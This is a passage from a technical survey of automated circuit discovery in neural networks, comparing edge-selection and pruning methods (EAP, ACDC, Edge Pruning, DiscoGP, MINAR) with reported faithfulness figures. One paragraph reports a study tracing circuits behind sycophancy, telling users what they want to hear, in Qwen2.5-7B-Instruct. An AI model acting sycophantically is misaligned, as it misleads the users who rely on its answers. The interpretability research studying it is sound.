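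Mueller and colleagues took a similar view when they built their benchmark. They acknowledge that top-k selection often gives circuits with no route from input to output, but they used it for almost every scoring method because they found that only one, information flow routes, needed greedy selection to perform well. With EAP-IG scores, top-k selection gave a CMD below 0.1 in 8 of the 11 model-task combinations they tested, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

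Information flow routes need a different rule because their scores only compare edges into the same node. The method scores an edge by how similar the sending node's output is to the receiving node's input, then scales the scores so that all edges into a node add up to 1. A score of 0.9 means that the edge supplies most of what its receiver gets, but the receiver may be irrelevant to the task. Sorting all edges together would therefore favour dominant inputs to unimportant nodes. Greedy selection instead considers only edges into nodes that already have a path to the output.

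Even so, the resulting circuits were poor. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, their CMD was 0.42, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. On the same task in the larger Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, they did worse than random circuits. Building from the output did not compensate for uninformative scores. Nikankin and colleagues also concluded that scores were the main limitation, after integer programming produced circuits with much higher total scores that were only slightly more faithful.

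The benchmark results are less reassuring for small circuits because CMD gives them very little weight. The EAP circuits that lost all their edges in clean-up had started with only 0.3% and 0.6% of GPT-2 small's edges.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, provide more detail about small circuits. Their method, EAP-GP, replaces EAP-IG's straight line between the two inputs with a path that follows the model's gradients, in order to avoid regions where the gradient is close to zero. It takes about five times as long as EAP-IG. Zhang and colleagues repeated the subject–verb experiment in GPT-2 small with all three kinds of score and found these levels of faithfulness:

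| Share of edges kept | Approximate number | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 230 | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| 1.0% | 325 | 0% | 14% | 37% |
| 1.3% | 420 | 22% | 47% | 70% |
| 1.6% | 520 | 34% | 72% | 83% |
| 2.5% | 810 | 76% | 85% | 96% |

EAP failed again on the smallest circuits, although it recovered earlier than in Hanna and colleagues' experiment. The pattern was similar on the indirect-object task, where the faithfulness of EAP's circuit was almost exactly zero with 1% of the edges and 35% with 1.3%. EAP-IG's circuit had a faithfulness of 43% with 1% of the edges. Zhang and colleagues also partly attribute EAP's failure to parentless heads. Their selection rule is not entirely clear, because they describe it as greedy but their pseudocode sorts all the edges and keeps the top ones.

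The table supports both parts of the defence. Better scores prevented the complete collapse in faithfulness, and larger circuits restored much of the lost faithfulness even with EAP's scores. But a connected circuit can still be unfaithful. EAP-IG's circuit with about 230 edges recovered only 6% of the model's performance, even though it must have contained a complete path, since its faithfulness was above zero.

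Zhang and colleagues found no collapse in larger models. At about 0.8% of the edges, EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement had a faithfulness of 82% in GPT-2 Medium and 90% in GPT-2 XL. But these circuits are much larger in absolute terms. They contain around 1,900 of GPT-2 Medium's 231,877 edges and 18,000 of GPT-2 XL's 2,235,025, far too many for a person to inspect one by one. Faithfulness may have stayed high because the larger models are easier to handle, or because the circuits were big enough to include the necessary edges.

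Better scores and a larger *k* therefore make disconnected circuits less of a problem but don't rule them out. He and colleagues object that top-k and greedy selection often leave pieces that need clean-up, and they build their neuron-level circuits from complete paths instead.

### Adding token positions

In 2025, Haklay and colleagues adapted backward greedy selection for circuits that distinguish between token positions. Most automatic methods add up an edge's scores over all positions, which can distort the ranking. A large positive score at one position can cancel a large negative score at another, and small effects at many positions can add up to a higher total than a large effect at a single position.

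To measure the first problem, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges for the indirect-object task twice, with and without cancellation between positions. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data. The second problem had an effect of similar size.

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores edges that cross positions, which link an attention head at one token to the same head at a later token through its query, key or value. These edges make paths longer. Two edges can link the embeddings to the output through any head in a graph without positions, but with positions, information about "John" needs at least three edges to reach the prediction after the final "to": one from the embedding of "John" to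 a head at that position, one to the same head at "to", and one to the logits.

Haklay and colleagues found that keeping only the highest-scoring edges often failed to connect the embeddings to the logits. They therefore search greedily backward from the logits at the final position, then run the forward sweep that this search needs. The sweep removes edges without replacing them, so the final circuit can be smaller than the edge budget.

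Sentences of different lengths pose a further difficulty, because the same position can play different roles in them. Haklay and colleagues divide each sentence into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year, and treat each span as one position while selecting edges. To test the resulting circuit, they translate it back into the edges of each sentence.

On the year-completion task, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. They also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on the indirect-object task, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3 8B, whose graph has around 26 million edges for that task. A plausible explanation for these gains is that an ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position, even if the edge matters at only one. The connectivity check is unlikely to explain them, since clean-up does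 not make a circuit more faithful when the replacement values come from a corrupted run.

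## Pruning the whole graph down to a circuit

Top-k and greedy selection both choose edges using fixed scores computed beforehand. Pruning starts from the complete graph and tests whether each edge is needed given the edges that remain. An edge may become necessary only after another edge that does the same job is removed, which a single fixed score per edge can't represent.

### Redundant edges and logic gates

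In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways edges can combine at the node that receives them. In an AND gate the node needs all its inputs, in an OR gate any one of them is enough, and in an ADDER gate each input adds its own contribution. They built each gate into a toy transformer with two attention heads feeding one MLP. Each head sends 1, except that the second head of the ADDER sends 1.5, and a removed edge carries 0. If *x* is the total input, the MLP computes ReLU(*x* − 1) for AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) for OR and ReLU(*x*) for ADDER.

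| Gate | Output with both edges | Without the first | Without the second | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Removing either OR edge alone leaves the output at 1, so activation patching gives both edges a score of 0. EAP also scores both edges 0, because the OR function is flat when both inputs are on. Ranking edges by these scores gives no basis for keeping either one, even though removing both changes the output to 0. Pruning in sequence removes the first edge because the output stays at 1, then keeps the second because removing it as well would change the output to 0.

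EAP-IG avoids this problem in the toy model because it takes some of its gradients at points where the OR function is still rising. With five steps, it gives each edge a score of 0.4, so top-k selection could keep both. The argument from OR gates therefore applies mainly to exact patching and plain EAP, not to every method that ranks edges.

Keeping one OR edge is enough for faithfulness, but it hides the model's second route. Chen and colleagues also want circuits to be complete, meaning that the behaviour should collapse when the circuit is removed from the model. They therefore run the test in both directions, patching corrupted values into a clean run and restoring clean values one edge at a time in a corrupted run. Restoring either OR edge takes the output from 0 to 1, so the second test finds both. It misses AND edges, which have no effect when restored alone. Adding the effects from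 the two tests finds all three kinds of gate.

On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the circuits found with the combined test damaged the behaviour more than removing ordinary circuits with the same number of edges. Faithfulness hardly changed for the two pruning methods tested, but EAP's circuits became clearly more faithful. The gate analysis predicts this difference, since the pruning methods already kept one edge of each OR gate and EAP kept none. In the indirect-object circuit, OR edges came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND edges came from heads with different functions.

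### ACDC, one edge at a time

ACDC, the best-known pruning method, comes from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Let *G* be the full graph, *H* the part that remains, and *D*(*H*) the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of *H*, averaged over the examples. ACDC works as follows:

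1. Set *H* equal to *G* and order the nodes from output to input.
2. At each node *v*, take the incoming edges *w*→*v* one at a time.
3. Run the model with *w*→*v* patched, along with every edge already removed.
4. Remove *w*→*v* for good if *D*(*H* without *w*→*v*) − *D*(*H*) is less than a threshold τ.
5. Return *H* after the last node.

On the year-completion task, a version that measured the difference in probability between right and wrong years kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On the indirect-object task, a run with τ = 0.0575 found nine attention heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

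The threshold has a large effect on the result. The nine-head circuit had none of the heads that lower the logit of the correct name. With τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges and recovered some of these heads, but also many heads that Wang and colleagues had not described. On the small model that completes documentation strings, a threshold of 0.005 gave a circuit with 258 of the 1,377 edges and a divergence of 0.33. A threshold of 0.095 gave a circuit with 34 edges and a divergence of 1.2, which on average scored a wrong variable name higher than the right one.

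A low threshold does not guarantee a low final divergence either. *D*(*H*) starts at zero and ends as the sum of all the changes that ACDC accepted. Each change is smaller than τ, but there may be more than 30,000 of them, so τ = 0.01 only guarantees a total below around 300. This bound is too loose to be useful, since a divergence of about 0.7 on the indirect-object task is already as bad as choosing between the two names at random.

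The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the order in which it tests edges, and the behaviour being studied doesn't determine which order is right. At an OR gate, ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues normally tested edges from later layers first and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads first. But for a small model that continues repeated sequences, they got better results by testing lower-numbered heads first.

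### How one pass can strand a node

ACDC never leaves a childless node in the circuit. It works backward from the output, so by the time it reaches a node, it has already tested all of that node's outgoing edges. If it has removed them all, the node cannot affect the output, and removing an edge into it changes the divergence by exactly zero. Since zero is below any positive threshold, ACDC removes every edge into that node.

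ACDC can, however, leave a node without parents, as the example graph with input *s* and output *t* shows. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the last edge ACDC tests at *t* is *c*→*t*. Removing it would raise the divergence by 0.07, so ACDC keeps the edge and moves to *c*. Removing *b*→*c* raises the divergence by 0.03, and removing *a*→*c* raises it by a further 0.04. Each rise is below the threshold, so ACDC removes both edges, leaving *c* without parents.

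Node *c* now receives only corrupted values, so keeping *c*→*t* makes no difference. Together, the two removals cause a loss of 0.07, exactly the loss that led ACDC to keep *c*→*t* when it tested that edge. ACDC does not test the edge again. A second pass would remove it but might strand other nodes.

More generally, a node with *n* incoming edges can lose all of them even if the effect of its outgoing edge was almost *n* times the threshold. The last MLP in GPT-2 small has 156 incoming edges, so pruning could remove a large effect a little at a time. This risk arises at ADDER gates but not at OR gates, where the last remaining edge carries the whole effect and survives the test. Chen and colleagues list ADDER gates among those that greedy pruning recovers in full. That is true of their toy model, where each input contributes a great deal, but not of a gate whose contributions all fall below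 the threshold.

ACDC thus gives the same one-sided guarantee as backward greedy selection, and its circuits need the same forward sweep. Conmy and colleagues applied this sweep to their nine-head circuit.

### Learning a mask over the edges

ACDC decides about edges one by one and cannot take a decision back. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead adjust all the edges together by gradient descent. Their method, Edge Pruning, leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge a mask, a number that says how much of the edge is present. A mask should finally be 0 or 1, but gradient descent needs something it can change gradually, so during training the mask can take any value in between. The input to node *v* is then

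input to *v* = Σ [ *m*ᵤᵥ · *z*ᵤ + (1 − *m*ᵤᵥ) · *z*′ᵤ ], summed over all edges (*u*, *v*).

This is the formula for testing a finished circuit, except that the mask *m*ᵤᵥ can be a fraction instead of only 0 or 1. An edge with a mask of 0.4 carries 40% of its clean value and 60% of its corrupted value.

To push the masks towards 0 and 1, training draws each one at random from an adjustable distribution. It takes a random number *r* between 0 and 1 and computes

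*q* = σ(⅔ · log(*r* / (1 − *r*)) + *a*),  *m* = min(1, max(0, 1.2*q* − 0.1)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *a* is the quantity that training adjusts for that edge. The second step stretches the range and cuts off the ends, so every *q* below about 0.08 becomes a mask of exactly 0 and every *q* above about 0.92 becomes exactly 1.

The loss combines faithfulness with size:

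loss = *D* + λ₁(*T* − *S*) + λ₂(*T* − *S*)².

*D* is again the divergence from the full model's predictions, *S* the current sparsity (the share of edges removed) and *T* the target sparsity. Gradient descent on the masks lowers the loss, while gradient ascent on λ₁ and λ₂ tightens the penalty when the sparsity is off target. In GPT-2 small, training took 3,000 steps, and the target rose steadily from zero over the first 2,500. The sparsity tends to settle a little below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set the final target as high as 1.1, which no circuit can reach.

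Edge masks alone did not produce very sparse circuits, so the method also gives each node a mask that can switch off all of its outgoing edges. After training, the method rounds any masks that are still fractions to 0 or 1. It takes the average of all the masks as the share of edges to keep, then searches for the cut-off that keeps that share. The cut-off usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on a version of the indirect-object task with 30 sentence patterns, keeping about 3.4% (1,100) of GPT-2 small's edges. The table shows each circuit's divergence from the full model on test sentences, where lower is better.

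| Method | 200 training examples | 400 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Edge Pruning needed 1.2% of the edges to match the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. The three methods were much closer on a version with a single sentence pattern and on a task of choosing between "he" and "she". Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that such simple tasks suit methods that evaluate one edge at a time.

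"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" also applies the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3,872,820 edges, on a task of evaluating logical expressions such as "(True and False) or True". When the prompt gave only an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79.25% of the problems correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt also included three worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 90% and 91.25% of the problems respectively, so they differed from it on more problems than the gaps in accuracy suggest.

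Edge Pruning does not enforce connectedness. The loss favours dropping loose edges, since they count towards the edge allowance without lowering the divergence, but neither the loss nor the rounding checks for complete paths. Suppose the edges of the path *s*→*b*→*d*→*t* end training with masks of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and the cut-off is 0.5. Rounding removes the middle edge, although it was still carrying part of its clean value during training, and the other two become loose unless other edges connect them. The node masks can also leave loose edges, because switching off a node removes its outgoing edges but not its incoming ones.

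### Pruning edges and weights together

An edge mask can show that one component reads from another without showing which of that component's weights are needed. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP, which learns a separate mask for each edge and each weight. Every mask is either 0 or 1 in the forward pass, and only the gradient calculation treats it as continuous. Training therefore never relies on a partially present edge, whereas training with Edge Pruning can.

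The loss has three parts:

loss = *L*(faithfulness) + λ₁ · *L*(completeness) + λ₂ · *L*(sparsity).

The faithfulness term is low when the circuit gives a high probability to the full model's answer. The completeness term is lowest when everything outside the circuit spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The sparsity term is the expected share of weights and edges that stay on. Completeness matters for OR gates because if one of two redundant edges is left out of the circuit, the rest of the model may still perform the task.

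Yu and colleagues replace the values on removed edges with zeros rather than corrupted values, which they argue leave too much of the original in place. On the indirect-object task, the values on an edge in the clean and corrupted runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The table gives the accuracy of circuits in GPT-2 small when everything outside them is set to zero and, in brackets, the share of edges kept.

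| Method | Grammatical agreement | Indirect object | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 85.2% (3.02%) | 51.6% (2.45%) | 0.1% (2.55%) |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 95.5% (2.87%) | 100% (2.97%) | 96.6% (3.15%) |
| DiscoGP, edges and weights | 98.0% (2.98%) | 100% (2.03%) | 98.5% (2.09%) |

The joint circuits also kept only 2% to 3% of the weights. The model without its joint circuit was right 49.2% of the time on the indirect-object task, which is about chance, so the rest of the model had little of the ability.

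The comparison with ACDC is less decisive than it looks, because ACDC selected its edges with corrupted values in the rest of the model, but its circuits were then tested with zeros there. The corrupted values are meant to resemble the clean ones and supply the sentence's grammar and setting, so the circuit only has to account for the choice between the names. With zeros, the circuit has to supply that background itself. DiscoGP's results show that small circuits can do this, but not that ACDC's circuits fail at the narrower task they were selected for.

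Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective ignores connectedness. After training, they search the graph and delete any part that has no path from the input or no path to the output, reasoning that these parts no longer affect the circuit's predictions. This is true of parts with no path to the output. But when everything outside the circuit is set to zero, deleting a node with no parents can change the predictions, so the circuit needs to be tested again afterwards. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies their method, DiscoGP, to models that process sound.

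### Different runs, different circuits

When several edges are interchangeable, pruning keeps one of them, and which one it keeps can depend on chance. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks. The circuits for each task were almost equally large and faithful, but any two typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges.

Chen and colleagues trace part of this variation to OR gates. They compared 30 circuits from each method and counted the edges on which each pair differed. For indirect-object circuits of 1,000 edges, switching to the combined test reduced the average difference by about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. EAP's circuits varied little to begin with because EAP ranks edges by a fixed calculation and always leaves out both sides of an OR gate.

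Circuits can differ far more when researchers search for different ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used DiscoGP's edge masks to find an indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit made the right name more likely than the wrong one every time, which is all the test required. An edge's absence from a pruned circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use that edge.

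### Filtering the graph before pruning it

Pruning takes much longer than computing EAP scores, so several researchers combine the two. Syed and colleagues recommended filtering edges with EAP before running ACDC. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses Edge Pruning for the second stage instead. Its method, HAP, ranks all the edges by the magnitude of their EAP scores, discards only the lowest, and learns masks over the rest.

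They tested it on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using circuits with 1,950 edges, about 6% of the total. Accuracy in the table is measured against the circuit found by hand.

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not given | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 seconds |
| HAP | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 seconds |

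HAP took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and gave circuits of nearly the same quality. It also kept four heads that Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, which stop later heads from copying the repeated name ("John" in the example sentence). These heads work together, so each has a low score on its own, and EAP lost some of them when it had to choose a small circuit directly. HAP's first stage keeps a larger part of the graph, so these heads were still there when the second stage evaluated them in combination. This result comes from a case study of one task in one model, and it shows an advantage over EAP rather than over Edge Pruning alone. Gu and colleagues say that they have not yet tuned the cut-off between the stages.

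*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) provides broader evidence that attribution undervalues some edges. Khadka used reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, to train a program to choose which edges to prune from the 3,000 with the highest EAP-IG scores in GPT-2 small. Across ten behaviours, 30% to 50% of the edges in the program's circuits had scores too low for a top-k circuit of the same size. Deleting those edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours.

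Khadka also ran ACDC on the full graph and compared the smallest circuit from each method that reached a faithfulness of at least 0.9, measured by divergence. ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine behaviours, though it needed thousands of model runs for each. On the indirect-object task, it kept 211 edges, compared with 1,000 for greedy selection from EAP-IG scores and 1,123 for the trained program. On a simple syllogism, it kept 108 edges, while greedy selection didn't reach 0.9 even with 3,000. The exception was naming a country's capital, where ACDC's faithfulness never rose above 0.72.

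ACDC looks better in these results than in those of Bhaskar and colleagues, who found that its circuit with 1,100 edges did worse than guessing on indirect objects. The different tests may explain the gap. Khadka used 20 pairs of sentences for each behaviour, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues mixed 30 sentence patterns and tested the circuits on about 36,000 new sentences. ACDC tests one edge at a time, which may work well on uniform examples and badly on varied ones.

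If the edges are filtered first, the pruning stage cannot restore any that the filter discarded. If EAP gives both edges of an OR gate a score of zero, a strict filter removes both before pruning can keep one. A strict filter may also remove the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP ranks low in subject–verb agreement. The number of edges the filter must keep depends on the behaviour. For continuing repeated sequences, Khadka found no faithful circuit until the filter kept about 16,000 of the top-ranked edges, roughly half of the graph.

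## Building a circuit from complete paths

MINAR, a method for graph neural networks by He and colleagues, adds edges to the circuit only as parts of complete paths. When it adds a high-scoring edge, it also adds a route from an input to that edge and a route from that edge to an output, so no loose edges need to be removed afterward.

### From a seed edge to a complete path

MINAR can use scores from EAP, EAP-IG or simpler methods. It averages each edge's scores before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative effects can cancel out, much as Haklay and colleagues found for token positions in language models. The selection works as follows:

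1. Sort the edges from highest to lowest score and start with an empty circuit.
2. Take the next edge on the list, and skip it if it is already in the circuit.
3. Otherwise, treat it as a seed edge. Find the complete path through it with the highest total score, and add the whole path to the circuit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has grown from *K* seeds or the list is empty.

Step 3 doesn't require a list of all the paths. Let *A*(*v*) be the highest total score of any path from an input to node *v*, and *B*(*v*) the highest total of any path from *v* to an output. Then

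*A*(*v*) = max [ *A*(*u*) + score(*u*, *v*) ], over all edges (*u*, *v*) into *v*,

*B*(*v*) = max [ score(*v*, *w*) + *B*(*w*) ], over all edges (*v*, *w*) out of *v*,

with *A* = 0 at the inputs and *B* = 0 at the outputs. Because the graph has no cycles, its nodes can stand in an order in which every edge points forward. One pass through that order gives every *A*, and one pass in reverse gives every *B*. The best complete path through a seed edge (*i*, *j*) has the total

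*A*(*i*) + score(*i*, *j*) + *B*(*j*).

The search records which edge gave each maximum, so the path itself can be traced. It takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

In the example graph with input *s* and output *t*, MINAR starts with the highest-scoring edge, *a*→*c* (9). The only way into *a* is *s*→*a* (1), and the only way out of *c* is *c*→*t* (6), so the path totals 1 + 9 + 6 = 16. The next edge on the list is *d*→*t* (8). The best route into *d* goes through *b*, for 7 + 4 = 11, rather than through *a*, for 1 + 2 = 3, so this path totals 11 + 8 = 19. The next three edges are already in the circuit, so MINAR skips them.

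| *K* | Seed edge | Path | New edges | Edges in circuit | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*→*c* (9) | *s*→*a*→*c*→*t* | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | *d*→*t* (8) | *s*→*b*→*d*→*t* | 3 | 6 | 35 |
| 3 | *b*→*c* (3) | *s*→*b*→*c*→*t* | 1 | 7 | 38 |
| 4 | *a*→*d* (2) | *s*→*a*→*d*→*t* | 1 | 8 | 40 |

*K* is the number of seeds, not edges. Each seed adds at least one edge and at most a whole path, so a researcher can't choose the exact size of the circuit. Here, no value of *K* gives a circuit of four or five edges. To keep the circuit within a limit on edges, the algorithm would have to stop before adding a path that exceeds it.

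The circuit for *K* = 1 also differs from the complete path with the highest total, *s*→*b*→*d*→*t* with 19. MINAR finds the best path through the best edge, and the other edges on that path may have low scores.

### Connected by construction

The resulting circuit is always connected, for two reasons. First, the route into *i*, the seed edge and the route out of *j* together form a path, because a node on both routes would create a cycle from that node to *i*, on to *j* and back. Second, MINAR adds every node and edge as part of a complete path and never removes anything, so each still lies on a complete path inside the final circuit, as the definition of a connected circuit requires.

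The proof requires only that the seed edge lie on some complete path in the full graph. If a neuron has no outgoing edges, no complete path runs through the edges into it, so the algorithm has to skip them.

The proof doesn't depend on the scores, so MINAR would return a connected circuit even if the scores were random. A connected result is therefore not evidence that the scores are good. Building from paths doesn't exclude any connected circuit in principle, since every connected circuit is a union of complete paths.

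### Deleting strong edges or adding weak ones

Clean-up removes edges that a missing link leaves disconnected, while path completion adds the link. When top-k selection keeps six edges of the example graph, clean-up deletes *a*→*c*, the strongest edge, because *s*→*a* is missing. The five remaining edges have a total score of 28. MINAR's six-edge circuit keeps *a*→*c* by including *s*→*a*, the weakest edge, and has a total score of 35.

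The better response depends on why the link has a low score. When a very weak link leads into a very strong edge, one of the two scores is usually wrong. If the link's score is too low, path completion corrects the error, while clean-up makes it worse by deleting the strong edge. If the strong edge's score is too high, clean-up is right to delete that edge, because it should not be in the circuit, and path completion wrongly builds a path through it.

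Path completion would have prevented the collapse that Hanna and colleagues saw in EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement, because any seed edge leaving GPT-2 small's first MLP would bring in an edge leading into it. But it might not bring in the most important one, the direct edge from the embeddings. A path can also reach the MLP through a head in the same layer. That route adds two edge scores to the path's total, while the direct edge adds only one, which EAP underestimates. Path completion could therefore choose the route through the head and produce a connected circuit that lacks the direct edge.

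Adding links may also give much smaller circuits than deleting loose edges. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They looked for the edges that produce an activity pattern at layer 15 that makes the model more sycophantic. The 3,000 highest-scoring edges reproduced 103% of the effect but did not form complete paths from the input. The smallest connected circuit they tested that passed their 85% threshold had 16,451 edges. Another connected circuit, with 3,403 edges, reached 82%.

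A disconnected set could score so well because their test sets every edge in the circuit to its value from the clean run. An edge next to the target then carries the correct value even if nothing in the circuit could compute it. Under the usual test, in which the circuit computes its own values, the set would score 0.

Connecting the original 3,000 edges would take at most 870 more, rather than 13,000. The model has 15 layers before the target, each with 28 heads and one MLP, for a total of 435 components, and two edges are enough to connect each component. Many of these added edges might carry little information, however. The size of a connected circuit also varies greatly with the behaviour. For the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found a connected circuit of only 699 edges that reproduced 99% of the corresponding effect.

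### Ten edges for shortest paths

He and colleagues first tested MINAR on a network for which theory predicts the smallest possible circuit. The network takes a graph such as a road map and estimates each point's shortest distance from a source. It has two layers, which correspond to two steps of the Bellman–Ford algorithm. In each step, every point *v* updates its distance by comparing the routes through its neighbours:

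new distance of *v* = min [ distance of *u* + length of road (*u*, *v*) ], over all neighbours *u*.

The source starts with a distance of 0 and all other points with 1,000, which means "not reached yet". Each layer of the network has two MLPs. The aggregation MLP processes each neighbour's state together with the length of the road to it, and the network takes the minimum of the results. The update MLP then combines this minimum with the point's own previous state.

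Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, worked out how few nonzero weights such a network can have. With *L* layers, MLPs of *m* layers each and *n* steps of the algorithm, the minimum is

*mL* + *mn* + *n*.

The update MLPs need at least one weight in each layer, which gives *mL*. Each step of the algorithm also needs an aggregation MLP with one weight per layer, plus an extra weight to take both a distance and a road length as input. When *L*, *m* and *n* are all 2, the minimum is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. These ten weights form a chain of eight edges with two side edges that bring in road lengths. MINAR could produce this circuit from as few as three seeds, one for a path of eight edges and two for the remaining edges.

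Nerem et al. also proved that if a network comes close enough to the minimum of a loss that penalizes nonzero weights, it must carry out Bellman–Ford almost exactly, even on graphs much larger than those it was trained on. He et al. therefore knew what a correct circuit should look like.

To score the edges, they corrupted the inputs by setting all road lengths to zero and swapping the starting values, so the source had 1,000 and every other point had 0. MINAR found a circuit of ten edges. They tested it on 300 graphs with up to 200 points, although the training graphs had at most six. The loss adds up the relative errors |1 − true distance / predicted distance| for the points within two steps of the source, then averages these sums over the graphs.

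| Version of the network | Edges | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 18,240 | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 10 | 0.0545 |
| Network without the circuit | 18,230 | 21,871 |

The circuit did slightly better than the full network, which suggests that the weights outside the circuit only added small errors. The last figure shows that the network can't compute distances without the circuit, but the figure is so large partly because the error formula divides by the predicted distance. Predictions close to zero therefore produce enormous errors.

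The result held up when He and colleagues trained the network from four other starting points. The circuits used different neurons but did the same computation. In an earlier version of the experiment, points did not count as their own neighbours, so the update MLP had to compare a point's previous distance with the best route through its neighbours. MINAR found a circuit of 17 edges that does this through the identity

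min(*x*, *y*) = *x* − ReLU(*x* − *y*),

where *x* is the best distance through a neighbour and *y* the point's previous distance. The circuit's loss was 0.0599, compared with 0.0642 for the full network.

These experiments show that MINAR can return a correct circuit, but they are not a hard test of its selection rule. He and colleagues trained the networks with an L1 penalty, which makes the important edges stand out. EAP scores, EAP-IG scores and weight magnitudes all led to the ten edges, even though weight magnitudes can be computed without running the network. Only WeightGrad, which scores each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, failed to find the minimal circuit. It needed 12 edges.

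Networks trained without the penalty would be a harder test. Nerem and colleagues trained the same kind of network both ways, and the test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. Only the network trained with the penalty came close to a sparse version of Bellman–Ford.

### A shortcut and a shrinking circuit

MINAR was more informative when He and colleagues trained one network on two tasks. The network had to predict shortest distances and which points are reachable from the source. The standard algorithm for reachability is breadth-first search (BFS), which spreads out from the source one step at a time. For the reachability task, the network received a separate input, with a 1 at the source and a 0 everywhere else, and it classified all the test points correctly.

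The circuit MINAR found has 11 of the network's 18,432 edges and is almost identical to the Bellman–Ford circuit. On its own, it had a loss of 0.0499 on shortest distances and classified 98.3% of points correctly. Without the circuit, the network's accuracy fell to 82%, the same accuracy it would get by calling every point reachable.

Inspecting the weights revealed that the network does not perform BFS. It computes the output for reachability as

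2.6463 − 0.2927 × *h*,

where *h* is the activation of a neuron that represents the shortest distance. The output is positive, meaning "reachable", when *h* is below about 9. This works because points that the algorithm has not reached keep a very large distance. But a point at the end of a long enough road would also count as unreachable. The test set did not expose the shortcut, even though its graphs were much larger than the training graphs, whereas a circuit of 11 edges is small enough to read weight by weight.

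He and colleagues also used MINAR to measure how the circuit for shortest distances alone shrinks during training. It had 73 edges and a loss of 0.0578 after 1,000 passes through the training data, 31 edges and a loss of 0.0565 after 2,000, and the final ten edges by 3,000. They argue that the extra edges were a necessary part of the early circuit, unlike the leftover circuits in some other networks, which memorize training examples and later disappear. The counts of 73 and 31 are upper limits because MINAR adds whole paths, and a more selective rule might have found smaller circuits that worked equally well.

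### Seven algorithms in one network

The largest experiment used a network trained on seven graph algorithms at once. Three of them depend on connection lengths: Bellman–Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm, which find shortest paths, and Prim's algorithm, which finds the shortest set of connections that links all points. The other four are BFS, depth-first search and two algorithms for finding points or connections whose removal would split the graph. On graphs with 80 points, the network's accuracy ranged from 36% for depth-first search to 98% for BFS.

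Each algorithm has its own small encoder and decoder, but all seven share a central processor, where He and colleagues looked for circuits. The network runs the processor repeatedly, feeding its output back in, but the computation graph covers only one run, so its 99,712 edges form no cycles. A complete path in this graph therefore crosses the processor once and does not trace the whole computation.

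To judge a circuit, they combined two proportions. Let *p* be the share of predictions that change when the circuit is removed, and *q* the share that stay the same when only the circuit is left. The characterization score is their harmonic mean,

2*pq* / (*p* + *q*).

A circuit with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6 scores 0.72, and a circuit that does well on only one measure gets a low score.

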